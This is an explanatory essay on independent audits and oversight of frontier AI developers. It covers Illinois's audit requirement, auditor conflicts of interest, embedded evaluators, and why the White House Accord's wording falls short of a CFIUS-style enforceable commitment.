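Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. National Law Review reports that the public will get a redacted summary, while the state's emergency agency and attorney general will get the full report. This will give the attorney general evidence that no outsider could have collected. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a developer that promised little will pass easily, even if its tests are poor.

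California's verification framework and auditor registry come from SB 813 and AB 1405. A registry can help exclude unqualified firms, but it doesn't require any company to accept an audit. Compulsory verification is still a proposal, so a developer with weak internal safeguards has little reason to volunteer for verification unless customers or insurers start to demand it.

Outside evaluators embedded in a company would be closest to the work. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Working inside the company every day, they could notice that staff had started using an untested new model. An annual auditor might find out ten months later, and a regulator might never find out.

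An embedded evaluator also depends on the company for access, and a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. The METR and Redwood Research investigators took no pay from OpenAI, which removed one conflict of interest, but they could study only what the company showed them. Unpaid work is also hard to sustain for years. A pledge would be more credible if the company published the evaluator's contract and the contract let the evaluator report serious findings to a regulator without the company's permission.

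Who pays the auditor matters more in this industry than in ordinary accounting because there are so few clients. Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects a harsh report to cost it five years of fees, or $25 million. If a lenient report carries a 10% chance of a later scandal that costs the firm $50 million, the expected loss is only $5 million. The firm then has a financial reason to be lenient, even if nobody there intends to deceive. The state could reduce this pressure by collecting the fees from the developer and assigning an auditor the developer can't dismiss.

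### The White House Accord and the CFIUS standard

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies wrote that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) criticizes the pact's wording. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can require companies to accept conditions. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The official says that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because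 nobody could prove claims worded that way false. A signatory that hired no auditor could still truthfully say it believed that each company should have one.

The companies promise that they "will meet regularly" to set standards and best practices. An outsider could check whether they met, but the promise does poorly on effectiveness because a meeting doesn't make any model safer. The accord also leaves the important questions about auditors to the companies and attaches no legal penalty to a bad finding or to refusing an inspection.

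A version closer to the CFIUS standard might read: "Each company will give an independent auditor the complete test logs of every frontier model before employees begin using it, and will send the auditor's report to the Commerce Department within 30 days." The department could check whether the reports had arrived, and the auditor could say whether it had received the logs. Experts would still argue about whether the tests were good enough, but a company that skipped them or kept the auditor out would clearly have broken the commitment. The clause would also need a penalty. CFIUS has leverage because a company wants its deal to go ahead, while the signatories of the accord were not waiting for permission to train or use their models.

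The accord may still have some legal effect. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already influence American negligence cases, because courts ask what was reasonable as well as what was common. In a 1932 case, the court found a breach of the duty of care because a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A lawyer suing one of the six companies could point out that its leader had signed a statement that each company should have controls and audits. That would help only after the weak safeguards had hurt someone.
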